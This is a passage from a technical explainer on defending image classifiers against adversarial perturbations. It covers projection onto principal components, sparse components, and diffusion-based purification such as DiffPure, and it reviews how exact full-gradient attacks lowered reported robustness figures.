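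The norm matters because each principal component usually involves many pixels, and a sup-norm attacker can change them all. On MNIST, changing every pixel by 0.1 can move an image by up to 2.8 along a component that weights all 784 pixels equally, but by only about 0.6 along one that uses 5% of them. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) tested such sparse components in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. Under FGSM with a limit of 0.1, a small network using sparse components kept more than 95% accuracy on MNIST, while one using ordinary components fell below 80%. At a limit of 0.2, the sparse network's accuracy was about 70% and the other's was close to chance.

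As this explanation predicts, sparse components had a smaller advantage under Euclidean attacks, because a Euclidean attacker can move an image equally far along any component of length 1. Steunou and colleagues compared the two kinds of projection only with each other, so their results do not show how much protection either one adds over a network without projection.

### When the discarded components carry the label

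Projection reduces accuracy if the discarded components contain information about the label that the others lack. The reduction was small for the classifiers in Bhagoji and colleagues' table, but keeping only 30 of the 561 motion-sensor components lowered the SVM's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. If two classes differ only by a faint watermark in the discarded components, accuracy falls to chance.

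The loss can be worth accepting. In the earlier example of birds and insects, discarding the beak coordinate slightly lowers clean accuracy but protects the classifier from attacks large enough to cross the narrow gap along that coordinate.

Projection is likely to reduce accuracy more for photographs. In CIFAR-10, for example, high frequencies help identify the classes. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) found that classifiers given only the low-variance part of images reached higher test accuracy than those given only the high-variance part, at every level of filtering.

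Robust classifiers do not necessarily rely on the highest-variance directions. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) found that, on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the weights of adversarially trained networks overlapped less with the leading principal components than those of cleanly trained networks. The paper also built a projection into the networks' input layer and concluded that the projection conflicted with the aims of adversarial training.

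### Purifying images with a diffusion model

A flat subspace must include every direction in which any image in the dataset varies, so it has many more dimensions than the image manifold. A method that moved each input to the nearest realistic image could therefore remove many more directions than projecting onto the subspace does. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues' attacks needed perturbations about six times as large when confined to the manifold, which suggests how much robustness an ideal method of this kind might add.

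Generative models offer an approximation, called adversarial purification. DiffPure, a widely used baseline, relies on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It has three stages:

1. Add enough random noise to the input to drown out a small perturbation.
2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model trained on clean images.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

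The connection with principal components is exact for normally distributed data. Let $\lambda$ be the variance along a component and $s^2$ the variance of the added noise, measured on the scale of the original input. If the model removes noise perfectly, the average purified image retains a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + s^2}$$

of any perturbation along that component. With $s = 0.1$, this is 99% at $\lambda = 1$, 50% at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1% at $\lambda = 0.0001$. Purification of such data is thus a gradual form of projection. It also replaces the removed detail with random detail, so it loses label information along low-variance directions too.

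With real images, purification rarely recovers the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect local perturbations instead of reversing them.

Diffusion purifiers are difficult to test fairly because the attacker needs the gradient through the whole denoising process, which normally takes too much memory, and because the random noise changes the result each time. DiffPure's original evaluation used approximate gradients. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients by storing the image after each denoising step and recalculating the steps one at a time. They averaged each attack step over 20 random purifications, then evaluated each finished attack on 50 new purifications.

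| Dataset and classifier | Sup-norm limit | Accuracy under attack in DiffPure's evaluation | Accuracy under Du and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 70.64% | 42.75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 40.93% | 22% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4/255 | 44.39% | 34% |

Purification still provides substantial protection on CIFAR-10, where similar attacks reduce an undefended network's accuracy to 0%. The exact figures are uncertain because Du and colleagues used only 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. When they attacked another sample of 60 CIFAR-10 images three times, accuracy was between 55% and 58%.

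Attacks that used a common shortcut, treating the purifier's output as equal to its input when computing gradients, left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 86%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that the shortcut works for blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image little, but not for diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably.

The protection also depends on the purifier's training data. Du and colleagues tested another diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under attack was 35% when they trained the purifier on CIFAR-10, 38% with a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and only 8% with photographs of food. Accuracy on unattacked images was still 83% with the food-trained purifier, so high accuracy on unattacked images does not show that a purifier protects against attacks.

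Even full-gradient tests need a careful definition of success. In a small test in *Keep It Real* (2025), only 14% of 64 images were classified correctly at all 100 steps of an attack on a diffusion purifier. This measure exaggerates the attacker's success because it counts an attack as successful even if one unlucky draw of noise caused the error.

Tests of newer purifiers still vary in strength. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) warns that the standard version of AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and uses full gradients instead. *TARO* (2026) reports the best accuracy under sup-norm attack among the purification methods it compared on CIFAR-10. But its attacks took 20 steps and approximated the gradient through the purifier in a single step, whereas Du and colleagues used 100 steps and exact gradients. A full-gradient attack might therefore lower TARO's accuracy as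 much as it lowered DiffPure's.
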